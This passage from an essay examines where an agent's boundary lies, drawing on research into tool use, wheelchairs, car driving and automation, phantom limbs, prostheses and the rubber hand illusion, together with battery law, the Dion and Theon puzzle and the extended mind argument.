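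*Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency during virtual tool-use training* (2023) reports that people training with a virtual tool developed a feeling of ownership over it, but not a feeling of control. Its full title links the change to an altered body schema. The result may not carry over to a real stick, but it is evidence against the claim that tools always fall outside what people feel to be their body.

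Movement planning and sensing therefore favour counting an ordinary stick in use as part of the agent, while felt ownership and physical continuity with the body favour leaving it out. Direct control is inconclusive, because Dennett's point about the beaver's dam and limbs applies equally to a stick and a hand.

More experiments on the body schema might not resolve this, because researchers disagree about what would make a tool part of someone. *The Embodiment of Objects* (Schettler, Raja and Anderson, 2019) compares two approaches. One holds that a tool is embodied when it enters the brain's representation of the body. The other, radical embodiment, requires only that the tool and the body work together as a single system, whatever the brain represents. Radical embodiment is close to Bateson's view and fits the loops of sensing and moving that Barandiaran and colleagues allow as a basis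 for individuality. Under this approach, a practised cane user and the cane could form one system even if Cardinali's experiments had found nothing.

### Putting the stick down

When someone lets go of a stick, sensing through it stops at once, because nothing carries vibrations from the ground to the hand. Other effects of using a tool can fade while it is still in the hand or last after it is put down. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* (2022) notes that the enlarged visual fields in Iriki's monkeys faded when the animals went back to taking food by hand. In one group of patients with extinction, the effect of a tool disappeared after they rested for a while with it still in their hands. The changes in arm movement that Cardinali and colleagues measured persisted through at least the 10 to 15 minutes of testing after people put the grabber down.

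For those minutes, an empty-handed person moves as if their arm were longer than it is. If the agent's boundary followed the body schema exactly, it would run through empty air beyond the fingertips. The body schema therefore shows how an agent plans its movements, but it can include parts that don't exist.

Years of practice might have a more lasting effect. Some researchers expected blind people to have an enlarged map of the hand in the brain's primary touch area, because they rely on touch to read Braille and to avoid obstacles with a cane. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) finds the evidence for this unconvincing. It describes detailed scans of three people born without eyes, whose finger maps were no more pronounced than those of sighted people. The sample is small, and the scans mapped the fingers rather than how the brain represents a cane, so lasting changes elsewhere in the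 brain remain possible.

Letting go of the stick also changes how a definition of agency describes the walker. If the boundary stays at the palm, picking up the stick or putting it down is an action that changes the conditions of the agent's interaction with the environment (Q in the equations of Barandiaran and colleagues), because it alters what the agent can reach and feel. The agent's state, S, covers the same variables whether or not the hand holds the stick. If the boundary moves to the tip while the stick is in use, S includes the stick's position and motion until the hand opens. A model of that agent needs a rule for when to add these variables to S and when to remove them.

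Keeping the boundary at the palm avoids the need for such a rule. This is a good practical reason to keep it there for a tool that people pick up and put down all day, but a weaker one for equipment someone uses for most of their waking life, such as a wheelchair.

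## A wheelchair and a car

Vehicles such as wheelchairs and cars carry or enclose the body instead of sticking out from it as hand tools do. *What a car does to your perception* (Moeller, Zoppke and Frings, 2015) points out that people use hand tools mainly to do things to objects and vehicles mainly to travel. A rake changes what one hand can reach, while a wheelchair or a car changes where the whole person can go.

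A vehicle's outer surface also serves some of the skin's functions. Someone reversing into a parking space has to keep the bumper clear of the wall, although a scrape on the bumper causes no pain. Unlike a stick, whose movement comes entirely from the person holding it, a car has a motor and may have sensors and software that steer or brake without the driver.

If the boundary is at the driver's skin, the agent's actions are turning the wheel and pressing the pedals, and the car is part of the environment. If the boundary is at the car's bodywork, the agent includes the car, and its actions include turning corners. People switch between these two boundaries without noticing. After a collision, a driver may say "he hit me", though neither person touched the other.

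### Being pushed and pushing oneself

In *The wheelchair as a full-body tool extending the peripersonal space* (2015), Galli, Noel and colleagues tested whether time in a wheelchair enlarges the near space that the brain represents around the whole body. They recruited students who could walk and had never used a manual wheelchair, and analysed results from 36 of them.

For the test, each student sat blindfolded in a wheelchair between two rows of loudspeakers, while a sound seemed to approach from the front or from behind. At some point small motors vibrated against the chest and back, and the student pressed a button as fast as possible. People react faster to a touch when a sound is close, so the distance at which the sound began to speed up the reaction gave an estimate of where peripersonal space ended.

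The students took this test before and after about 13 minutes of wheelchair exercises, which included rolling backwards, turning on the spot and going through doorways. Twelve students propelled themselves, and an experimenter pushed another twelve who could see and twelve who wore blindfolds. Afterwards, they all rated how much the chair had felt like an extension of their body, on a scale from 0 to 7.

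| Group | Edge of near space before | Edge of near space after | Chair felt like an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propelled themselves | 70 cm | 70 cm | 4.9 |
| Pushed, could see | 55 cm in front, 70 cm behind | 70 cm in front, 85 cm behind | 3.15 |
| Pushed, blindfolded | 50 cm | 50 cm | 3.63 |

Peripersonal space, the space near the body, grew only for the passengers, who sat still and watched. The people who moved the chair themselves felt more strongly that it was part of them and reported taking more care to protect it, but their peripersonal space stayed the same. Galli and colleagues suggest that these beginners were too busy handling the chair to take in anything beyond it, while the passengers saw their surroundings go past as they felt the chair move. If so, a larger peripersonal space is a poor sign that a vehicle has become part of an agent, because the passengers did not control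 the chair.

The evidence for the growth is weak, however. Each shift was a single step among the six distances tested. The groups also differed before the training by about as much as the training seemed to change them. The passengers' front edge ended at 70 cm, where the self-propelled group's edge had already been before training. The test of whether the three kinds of training had different effects fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

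Thirteen minutes of practice also can't show the effects of years of daily use. Galli and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people with spinal cord injuries come to include the wheelchair in their image of their body, but did not test any long-term users.

### Judging distance from the driver's seat

Drivers are easier to study after long practice. Moeller and colleagues tested 45 drivers, licensed for eight years on average, on a helipad in Trier. One group sat in a Ford Escort and another on a chair in the open. A third group sat on a chair at the height of the car seat, behind a black frame the size of a windscreen. The frame was there to check whether the car's effect came only from blocking part of the view.

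Each person looked at a traffic cone between 4 and 20 metres away and told an experimenter how far apart to place two other cones, so that the gap matched the distance between the person and the first cone. The drivers then drove for about ten minutes, the others walked for about as long, and everyone judged the distances again. The average judgements, in metres, were:

| Real distance | Chair, before walking | Chair behind frame, before walking | Car, before driving | Car, after driving |
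|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.55 | 3.51 | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 6.07 | 6.85 | 5.13 | 4.62 |
| 12 | 8.30 | 9.64 | 7.48 | 6.76 |
| 16 | 10.79 | 11.52 | 9.22 | 8.90 |
| 20 | 13.25 | 14.82 | 11.25 | 10.92 |

Everyone underestimated the distances, but the people in the car underestimated them more, even before they had driven it. Driving increased their error slightly, and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Walking made no significant difference to the other groups' estimates.

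Moeller and colleagues offered two explanations but did not try to separate them. A car makes far places easier to reach, which might make them look closer. Or the drivers might have included the car in their body schema and measured from its front end. The researchers had asked for the distance between the cone and "themselves", so if the second explanation is right, the drivers answered correctly for an agent that extends to the bumper.

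The second explanation, that the drivers measured from the bumper, may account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. A bumper sticks out by the same amount however far away the cone is, so measuring from it should shorten every judgement by roughly the same length. But the gap between the drivers' judgements and those of the people behind the frame grew from about 1 metre for the nearest cone to 3.6 metres for the furthest. Moeller and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with cars that have longer or shorter fronts, and with a car that obviously can't be driven because it has no tyres.

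### Steering, braking and choosing the route

Both experiments concern how people perceive the space around a vehicle. Driver assistance raises the separate problem of who or what is acting. Suppose a woman is driving to work in a car that can keep itself in its lane, brake in an emergency and suggest a route. Barandiaran and colleagues' second condition for agency is that the agent be an active source of what happens. Under this condition, who or what is acting differs for each function.

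Engineers already divide driving this way. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) quotes a standard scale on which a Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, while the human does everything else. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, although at Level 3 a human must still take over on request.

When the woman turns into a side street, she steers with her arms. When her attention wanders and the car drifts, the lane-keeping system steers it back, and her part in that correction was switching the system on. In intermediate cases, she and the motor may both apply force to the steering at once. Having her hands on the wheel doesn't prove that she is steering. In their review, Wen and colleagues describe a study in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop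 the car from hitting an object in front of them. They also report that steering assistance lowers people's feeling of control.

Drivers can still feel in control of braking when the car brakes before they do. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021), 19 men drove in a simulator. In each of 40 trials, another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed down. In half of the trials, without the drivers' knowledge, the system began to brake 100 milliseconds after the other car began to slow, whether or not they touched the pedal. The drivers took about 700 milliseconds to react. At 60 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in the extra 600 milliseconds, a third of the gap.

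The drivers rated their control over the car's speed above 5 out of 7 on average, with no significant difference between assisted and unassisted trials. They apparently felt that they were braking even during the first 600 milliseconds, when the system was doing it. They also thought they had driven better with assistance. Wen and colleagues explain this by shared intention, because the system did what the drivers were about to do, only sooner. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop in the feeling of control, and the result might have been different if the drivers had known about the system.

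The decision about which route to take can be entirely separate from the movement of the car. The woman picks the destination, the navigation software selects the roads, and she makes each turn by hand. If she follows every instruction without thinking about it, the software determines the route, although she does the steering. If she ignores an instruction because she knows the street floods, she is choosing the road again, even though the brakes work the same way as before.

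Which boundary contains the source of the action depends on the function. For a deliberate turn, it can follow the driver's skin. For the emergency stop, it has to include the car's sensors and brakes, and for the route it may have to include a server in another city. A single boundary around all of these would contain an agent that performs all three functions, but treating them as one agent leaves out whether the driver was paying attention. An accident investigator needs to know that, and so has a reason to draw the boundary at her skin. A cyclist deciding whether to pull out only needs to know what the car and driver will do together.

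### Where the law puts the edge of a person

Courts also have to decide where a person ends, because they treat touching someone without permission differently from touching their belongings. Emmit Fisher, a mathematician at NASA, attended a meeting at a Houston hotel and joined the queue for a buffet lunch. The manager of the hotel's club snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that he could not be served because he was Black. Nobody touched Fisher's body, and he did not claim to have feared injury.

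A jury awarded Fisher $400 for the humiliation and $500 to punish the manager's malice, but two lower courts ruled against him. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.*, Justice Greenhill (1967) reversed them for the Texas Supreme Court and held that snatching the plate was battery, the civil wrong of intentional, unpermitted contact with a person. He relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which extends the person to anything "customarily regarded as part of the other's person". Its examples are clothing, a cane and anything directly grasped by the hand.

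The rule covers only intentional contact, which must be offensive if it does no physical harm. The object must also be connected to the body at the time, so the same plate lying on a table would presumably have been mere property. Greenhill also quotes a textbook that says the rule protects everything "in contact or connected with" the body, which taken literally would include the floor. The appeal to custom excludes the floor, but it also makes the boundary depend on what a given society regards as part of a person.

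The court reasoned that battery law protects a person's dignity, and that grabbing what someone holds can insult them whether or not their nervous system has adapted to the object. This boundary differs from the one the neuroscience suggests, because Fisher was only holding his plate, and merely holding a rake produced no such adaptation in Iriki's monkeys.

The opinion doesn't mention wheelchairs; its closest example is the cane. By the same reasoning, someone who angrily shoves an occupied wheelchair commits battery, because the chair is supporting the person's body. Someone who smashes the chair while its owner is asleep in bed only damages property, even though the owner may be unable to leave the house the next morning. Because the rule is based on contact, how much a person depends on the object doesn't matter.

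### Extending assault to devices used for thinking

In 2016 the philosophers Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, proposed a rule that follows dependence instead. They start from the disputed hypothesis that devices outside the body can be working parts of a person's mind. Their argument has two premises:

- Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is personal assault.
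- A device can be such a part if it is properly integrated into the person's thinking.

On this view, deliberately damaging a device that is integrated with a person is plausibly an assault. Integration here means continuous interaction in both directions. A laptop can qualify, but a shopping list doesn't, because the person only reads from it. Suppose the same malicious software wrecks two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. On this view, only the second owner has suffered an assault.

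Carter and Palermos base the first premise partly on a British legal definition of bodily injury, which covers "parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties". But that wording refers to parts of the body, and they acknowledge the objection that its author never imagined it covering anything else.

Their most persuasive case is Neil Harbisson, an artist born with black-and-white vision. A device attached to his skull turns colours into sounds, and the British passport agency let him wear it in his passport photograph. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask readers to imagine the officers had damaged the device and scrambled his sense of colour without hurting his body. They think it would be prejudice to call this mere property damage. But a court following Fisher could already treat pulling at the device as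 battery against him, because it is attached to him. The new part of their proposal concerns attacks from a distance, such as the one on the laptop.

The legal scholar Chatterjee reaches a similar conclusion in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, comparing interference with such objects to battery or false imprisonment. In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) objects that "extended assault" may be only a new name that follows from calling the device part of the mind. He argues that anyone who means more by the term wrongly assumes that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage.

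The objection is stronger in ethics than in law. Wrecking someone's only means of communication can be worse than giving them a light shove, whatever we call either act. But in Fisher the outcome depended on whether the act counted as battery. Texas courts did not compensate humiliation alone, so without a battery Fisher would probably have received nothing. That gives Carter and Palermos a reason to care about the legal category, but not a reason to think that a hacker's attack on a laptop belongs in it. Fisher was insulted face to face, while a hacker may not know whose laptop the software will reach.

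Carter and Palermos also consider the objection that people can replace a device but not a body part. They answer that, by this reasoning, once bionic limbs worked as well as natural ones, the loss of a natural arm through injury would count as mere property damage, because the arm could be replaced too. They concede that a backup can restore most of today's laptops within hours, so they shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and on the backups themselves. The reply about limbs convincingly shows that something replaceable can be part of a person, but it doesn't show that a laptop is part of its owner. A laptop, unlike a natural arm, isn't joined to the body.

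## A lost arm, its phantom and its replacement

Many people who lose an arm still feel it, as what doctors call a phantom limb, and some feel they can move its fingers. The agent now ends at the stump if its boundary is that of the physical body, but it still includes the missing arm if the boundary depends on what the person feels belongs to them.

### Feeling and moving a missing hand

Most people who lose part of an arm have a phantom. Touillet, Peultier-Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of phantom upper limb mobility encourage phantom-mobility-based prosthesis control*, interviewed 76 arm amputees, and 70 described painless sensations such as warmth, pressure or tingling, which always involved the fingers. Phantom legs are common too. In a registry of leg amputees, 233 of the 351 people with data on the question (66%) reported phantom sensations, according to *Pain After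 Lower Limb Amputations*. Many phantoms also hurt. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* found phantom pain in 72% of the South African amputees surveyed, and cites an estimate of 64% from an earlier review by the same team.

Of the 76 people in Touillet's interviews, 58 could move the phantom at will. Most of these could bend at least one finger, and 44 could open and close the whole hand. The movements were smaller and slower than those of the intact hand. One participant took 0.7 seconds to pinch and release with the intact hand but 14.2 seconds with the phantom. Daily training for a month or two cut the phantom's time to 4.8 seconds. For 26 people, repeating a movement was tiring, and the phantom could get stuck. The ability often lasts. Of 29 people interviewed more than ten years after their amputation, 22 could still move the phantom.

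A phantom can also change shape. In telescoping, which *The lived complexity of phantom limb telescoping* says affects between 14% and 32% of people with limb loss, the phantom hand seems to shrink and move towards the stump, and it may end up inside. A boundary based on felt ownership would then place the hand inside the upper arm, in space already filled by bone and muscle. Dreams don't give a consistent boundary for the felt body either. Of the 15 hand amputees described in *Gaze, behavioral, and clinical data for phantom limbs after hand amputation*, eight dreamed of themselves with both hands, two as amputees, and the rest had mixed dreams or could not say.

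When someone clenches a phantom fist, muscles in the stump tighten, in a pattern that differs from one phantom movement to another. But the clench changes nothing outside the skin, so it hardly counts as acting on the environment in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. If electrodes on the stump pick up the muscle signals and these control a motorised hand, the same effort can close its fingers around a cup. Touillet and colleagues studied phantom movements because they hope to control prostheses this way.

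### Does the brain redraw its map?

The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain that receives touch signals, contains a map of the body in which the hand's region lies next to the face's. For decades, textbooks taught that this map reorganises after a hand is amputated, because the hand's region loses its input and neighbouring regions take it over.

The idea came from experiments on monkeys. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (Makin and Flor, 2020) describes how, after the monkeys lost all feeling from an arm, neurones in the brain's hand region began to respond to touches on the lower face. Studies of people found a weaker effect. When amputees moved their lips, the activity on the side of the brain that had served the missing hand was centred about 8 mm closer to the hand region than on the other side. The lip and hand regions are 63 mm apart in people with both hands,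 so the lips had not come close to taking over the hand region.

Two further findings supported the older view. Brushing the face with a cotton swab produced sensations in the missing hand in 42.1% of the arm amputees in *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*. Several studies also found worse phantom pain in people whose brain activity for the lips had shifted further, although *Assessment of cortical reorganization and preserved function in phantom limb pain* notes that researchers have not replicated this consistently. Some therapists treat phantom pain with a mirror that reflects the intact hand where the missing one would be. In one study that Makin and Flor describe, this treatment reduced pain, and the brain activity for the lips moved back towards normal. They point out that the change in the brain could have caused the relief or resulted from it.

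These studies compared amputees with other people, or one side of an amputee's brain with the other. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to map the same person's brain before and after the loss. It followed three adults who had an arm amputated for medical reasons. Finding them took seven years because only three of the 18 people recruited completed the tests.

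Schone and colleagues scanned each of the three people twice before the operation and again three and six months after it, and scanned two of them once more later. In the scanner they tapped each finger in turn, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation they tapped the phantom fingers in place of the lost ones. The team also scanned sixteen people with both arms over six months to show how much a map varies without an amputation.

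The maps of the hand and lips stayed in place. A computer program that had learned to tell the fingers apart from scans made before the operation could also do so with the phantom fingers, and it did much better than chance for all three people:

| Participant | Last scan after amputation | Accuracy at the last scan | Treatment of the cut nerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.5 years | 90% | Surgeons connected them to other muscles or to grafts |
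| P2 | 5 years | 67% | Surgeons left them to retract |
| P3 | 6 months | 89% | Surgeons left them to retract |

P2's figure is low partly because earlier surgery had already limited the hand's movement before the operation. There were signs that the fingers' patterns became slightly less distinct, but the lips' region did not spread into the hand's region in anyone. The maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, which makes a slow spread unlikely.

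*Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025) reports Schone's explanation for the different result in monkeys. The experimenters touched the monkeys' remaining body parts and assigned each patch of cortex to whichever part produced the strongest response. They couldn't touch the missing finger, so they could never assign it any cortex, even if its neurones had kept their old connections.

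One outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *The Brain's Map of the Body Is Surprisingly Stable* thinks the study ends the debate, but others disagree. The neuroscientist Ben Godde told Askham that Schone and colleagues mapped movement while the monkey researchers mapped touch, and a map driven by touch might still change. Tamar Makin, who led the new study, answers that pursing the lips also stimulates their touch receptors. This is a good answer for the lips but not for the hand, since nobody can touch a phantom finger. Godde also suggests that the participants' damaged arms might have altered their maps before the first scan, but this fits poorly with the finding that brain activity for the hand was normal in that scan.

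In Science Media Centre Spain's *The "body map" integrated into the brain does not change* (2025), the neurophysiologist Juan de los Reyes Aguilar argues that amputation is a poor test of reorganisation because the nerve cells that served the hand survive and can still send signals. He adds that the surgeons connected the cut nerves to other muscles. They did this only for P1, however, and the other two people's maps were just as stable. His point about surviving nerve cells still applies to all three. He expects reorganisation to be more likely after a spinal cord injury, which cuts the signals off completely.

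Nerve damage can change the map in another way. For *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* (2026), Weber, Marshall and colleagues vibrated the fingertips of 21 people whose severed hand nerves had regrown after surgery and 30 uninjured people. In the patients' maps, the fingers were as distinct from one another as usual, but their arrangement had changed, most clearly around the middle finger. Regrowing nerve fibres have nothing to guide them and can end up in the wrong finger, so Weber and colleagues think that the cortex may have changed little but be receiving scrambled signals. They also cite evidence that finger maps remain normal after a spinal cord injury, which counts against de los Reyes Aguilar's prediction.

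*Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance*, published in August 2026, still favours the older view because two patients with phantom pain had enlarged motor maps of the stump, which shrank as treatment reduced the pain. But even the first ones were made after the amputations, so they can't show that amputation enlarged the maps.

Researchers have directly compared maps from before and after an amputation in only three people, but the 26 long-term amputees had similar results. A large-scale takeover of the hand's region in adults now looks unlikely. Smaller changes, or changes that would show up only in response to touch, remain possible.

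Cardinali's volunteers moved as if they had a longer arm for some minutes after putting down a grabber, but the brain can keep a detailed map of a hand for five years after the hand is gone. This matters for the agent's boundary because the map of a lost hand is an even less reliable guide to what the agent has to act with.

### The rubber hand illusion

People can also come to feel that they own a hand that was never theirs. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published the standard demonstration in 1998, and Schettler and colleagues describe the procedure:

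1. The participant rests the left arm on a table, behind a screen that hides it.
2. The experimenter puts a rubber hand in view, in a position a real hand could take, and asks the participant to look at it.
3. The experimenter strokes the real hand and the rubber hand at the same time with two paintbrushes.
4. The participant rates nine statements, such as "It felt as if the rubber hand were my hand".

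Ten to 15 seconds of stroking can be enough for people to agree with that statement, though they agree much less if the two brushes are out of step. When asked to point to their hidden hand, they tend to point too close to the rubber one. In some experiments they could still reach accurately with the real hand, so the illusion had changed where they felt the hand was without changing how they moved it. Other experiments did find worse movements, so whether the illusion affects movement is still an open question.

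The object doesn't have to look like a hand. In another experiment, researchers put sticking plasters on the participant's hidden hand and on the table top, and stroked both. Many participants said that the table felt like their hand, and they sweated slightly when an experimenter pulled at the table's plaster. If an agent's boundary included everything that felt like part of its body, it would briefly include part of the table.

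Psychologists disagree about how much of this is suggestion. Peter Lush and his colleagues reported in 2020 that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion also tend to report a stronger rubber hand illusion. Lush also found that people who had only been told about the procedure predicted the usual pattern of answers. He thinks many participants pick up what the experimenter expects them to feel, and that some can then produce the feeling in themselves. On this account the feeling is genuine, but it is evidence about imagination and not about how the brain combines sight with touch.

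Henrik Ehrsson and his colleagues reanalysed Lush's data. Suggestible people gave higher ratings whether the brushes were in step or out of step, so suggestibility did not predict the difference between the two conditions, which is the usual measure of the illusion. Lush and Anil Seth replied that expectations can affect this difference too, because participants can guess that they are meant to feel less when the brushes are out of step.

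That reply is weaker for very short delays. Marie Chancel and Ehrsson asked people which of two rubber hands felt more like their own, and differences of a small fraction of a second in the timing of the strokes affected their choice. Participants would struggle to form expectations about delays they barely notice. Suggestion probably makes the reported illusion stronger, and may account for all of it in some people, but the timing of sight and touch seems to matter as well.

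In *Feeling (in)complete*, researchers tested a recent variant of the illusion on people who had lost part of a leg. They stroked each participant's stump while the participant watched matching strokes on a complete artificial leg. The participants felt that they owned the artificial leg, and their sense of whether their own body was complete also changed. Stroking the remaining leg instead had a similar effect.

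### A hand, a tool or neither

A prosthetic arm does some of a hand's work but can be taken off like a tool. Engineers often hope that the user's brain will treat it as a hand. An earlier study from Makin's laboratory seemed to support this hope, because visual areas that respond to hands reacted more strongly to pictures of prostheses in people who used their own prosthesis more.

Roni Maimon-Mor and Makin tested the idea more directly in 2020. They scanned the brains of people with one hand, some of whom had been born that way, as they looked at pictures of hands, tools and prostheses. Hands and tools produce different patterns of activity in the visual area they studied. A picture of a prosthesis should produce a pattern closer to the one for hands if the brain represents prostheses as hands, or closer to the one for tools if it represents them as tools.

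Neither happened. Different kinds of prostheses produced patterns that resembled one another, as if they formed their own category. This was clearest in the people who used a prosthesis most. When users looked at their own prosthesis, their patterns were even less like those for hands than two-handed people's patterns were when they looked at a similar device. Practice had apparently made the prosthesis more distinct from a hand. But the experiment measured how people see a prosthesis, and the parts of the brain that plan movement might represent it differently.

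Users' accounts also suggest that a prosthesis is something between a hand and a tool. Users of motorised prostheses in Touillet's study said that controlling the device felt clearly different from moving the phantom, and that they never confused the two. Three people felt discomfort because the phantom and the prosthesis were in different places. Two had stopped wearing the prosthesis, and the third had taught himself to move the phantom into it.

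Most prostheses give the user no sense of touch. *Somatosensory Misalignment* describes one way to provide it, which is to move the arm's remaining nerves to the chest muscles or the stump, where they grow into the skin. Weber and colleagues note that a touch on the chest can then feel like a touch on the missing hand. In 2011, Paul Marasco and his colleagues tested two amputees whose nerves had been moved this way. A small robot pressed the skin over the moved nerves whenever something touched the prosthetic hand, and both came to feel more strongly that the prosthesis was part of them. In 2019, Giulio Rognini and his colleagues stimulated the nerves of two amputees directly while lighting up the matching finger of the prosthesis. Both felt ownership of the prosthesis, and their telescoped phantoms seemed to stretch out into it.

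These studies are very small, and they share the rubber hand illusion's problem with suggestion. Feedback also has limits that more practice may not remove. Max Ortiz-Catalan and his colleagues followed three people whose prostheses were fixed to the bone and connected to their nerves. They felt touch from a sensor in the prosthetic thumb somewhere else on the phantom hand. They could see the mismatch every time they picked something up, but the felt position didn't move to the thumb even after long use. This agrees well with the stable maps that Schone and colleagues found.

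The case for counting a prosthesis as part of the agent is much stronger than the case for counting a cane if the prosthesis is bolted to the bone, moves when the user tries to move a hand, and lets the user feel what it touches. The brain's placing it in a visual category of its own is a weak reason to exclude it, since something can be part of an agent even if it doesn't look like a hand to the agent's brain.

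### Limbs that people disown

Some people have the opposite experience and feel that one of their own limbs is not theirs. This can happen after a stroke, usually on the right side of the brain, and the patient may insist that their left arm belongs to a relative or a doctor. Schettler and colleagues describe a patient with brain damage who disowned an arm, including the hand and the wedding ring on it. The patient recognised the ring as soon as someone took it off, so it had seemed to belong to someone else only because it was on the disowned hand.

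Such patients often can't move or feel the limb, so their denial might be a confused response to that loss. People with body integrity dysphoria, which the World Health Organization now lists in its classification of diseases, can feel and move the limb normally. They know it is part of their body, but it has often felt foreign to them since childhood, and some want a surgeon to remove it.

Felt ownership is good evidence of how people experience their bodies, and it explains why someone might want an amputation, but it is a poor test of where the agent ends. People can feel ownership of a rubber hand that is not part of them, and they can lack that feeling for a healthy leg that is. The test would make the disowned leg part of its owner's environment, like a shoe, even though the owner walks on it and their blood keeps it alive.

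### Dion and Theon

When someone wakes up after losing an arm, nobody doubts that it is the person who went into the operating theatre. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus found a puzzle in this more than two thousand years ago. In the form that philosophers now discuss, Dion is a man with two feet, and Theon is the whole of Dion apart from his left foot. Theon is like one of the overlapping candidates in the problem of the many, except that he lacks a foot instead of a few atoms. A surgeon now removes the left foot. Each of these claims seems true:

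- Before the operation, Dion and Theon are different, because only Dion has a left foot.
- Dion survives, because people can survive the loss of a foot.
- Theon survives, because he has lost nothing.
- Afterwards, Dion and Theon consist of the same matter in the same place, so they are one and the same thing.

The claims can't all be true. If Dion and Theon are now the same thing, they always were, so before the operation a single thing both had and lacked a left foot.

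Chrysippus answered that Theon perishes. This seems backwards, since Dion had the operation. Michael Burke defended the answer in 1994 by arguing that what a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is. Before the operation, Theon was only a large part of a person. Afterwards, only one thing remains, and it is a person. A mere part of a person can't become a person, so the survivor is Dion. Burke's view implies that Theon stops existing even though nothing inside him has changed.

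Peter van Inwagen argues that Theon never existed. By his rule, only a life joins particles into a larger object. The particles in all of Dion except his foot had no life separate from Dion's, so they made up nothing. This rule removes the puzzle, but it also implies that feet and arms don't exist.

Van Inwagen's answer seems too drastic for anyone who wants to say that an arm is part of an agent. Burke's answer allows arms and feet to be parts of a person, and it is easier to accept once we notice that Theon was always an odd object, defined only by an imaginary line across an ankle. Dion survives on both answers.

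Dion survives because a person, unlike a set of parts, can continue to exist when the parts change. A set is defined by its members, so the set that includes the left foot is different from the set that doesn't. Philosophers disagree about what has to continue for a person to survive. Some say the life of the body and others say memories, plans and character, but a man who loses a foot keeps all of these. His heart and lungs still supply the rest of his body. The processes that Barandiaran and colleagues treat as marking off an individual continue without the severed foot, which decays because they no longer reach it.

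## A notebook used as memory

Dion still has his memories after losing a foot because they are in his brain, but someone who keeps memories on paper could lose them by leaving a bag on a train. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that written notes, though outside the skull, can be part of a person's mind if they play the right role in that person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine the shape turned, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape as quickly, we would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general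 rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head.

They then apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument runs as follows:

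1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory, ready to use.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding what someone does, wherever it is stored.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory plays for her.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the entry is part of that belief.
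5. The notebook is outside Otto's body, so part of his mind is too.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Clark and Chalmers defend it by comparing explanations. Inga went to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was there. We could explain Otto's trip by saying that he only believed the address was in his notebook, and that the notebook gave 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers call this explanation "one step too many", because we would then have to mention the notebook when explaining almost everything Otto does.

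One objection is that Otto has to read the address, whereas Inga remembers it. "The Extended Mind" replies that reading the notebook is perceiving something outside the mind only if the notebook is outside the mind, which is the point in dispute. This reply removes the objection but gives no reason to think the notebook is inside the mind.

The formal description of Otto depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the boundary is at his skin, the address in the notebook is an observation, and his policy uses it to choose which way to walk. If the boundary includes the notebook, the address is already in the agent's memory, and opening the notebook is an internal step. Someone who secretly changed the address would be giving the agent false evidence if the boundary is at the skin, but altering the agent itself if the boundary includes the notebook.

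### The four conditions

Few people would say that a tourist who looks something up once in a guidebook believed it already. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case different:

- Constant use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- Ready access: he can get the information without difficulty.
- Automatic trust: he accepts what he reads without checking it.
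- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They consider the first three features crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since someone might acquire a belief without ever consciously accepting it. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it involves a belief, and some cases may have no definite answer. In 1998, they thought the Internet would probably lack several of these features for most people. Ten years later, Chalmers wrote that the iPhone he had bought a month before was already part of his mind. Jerry Fodor quotes the passage in *Where is my mind*, his review of a book by Clark in the London Review of Books.

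Other people can meet the conditions too. If a person relies on their partner to remember things, some of that person's beliefs may be in the partner's head. The two minds would then overlap, even though their bodies are separate.

### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a thinking system does not make something part of it. The kidneys need the heart to pump blood to them, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys. Similarly, a notebook could affect Otto's thinking without any of the thinking happening in the notebook.

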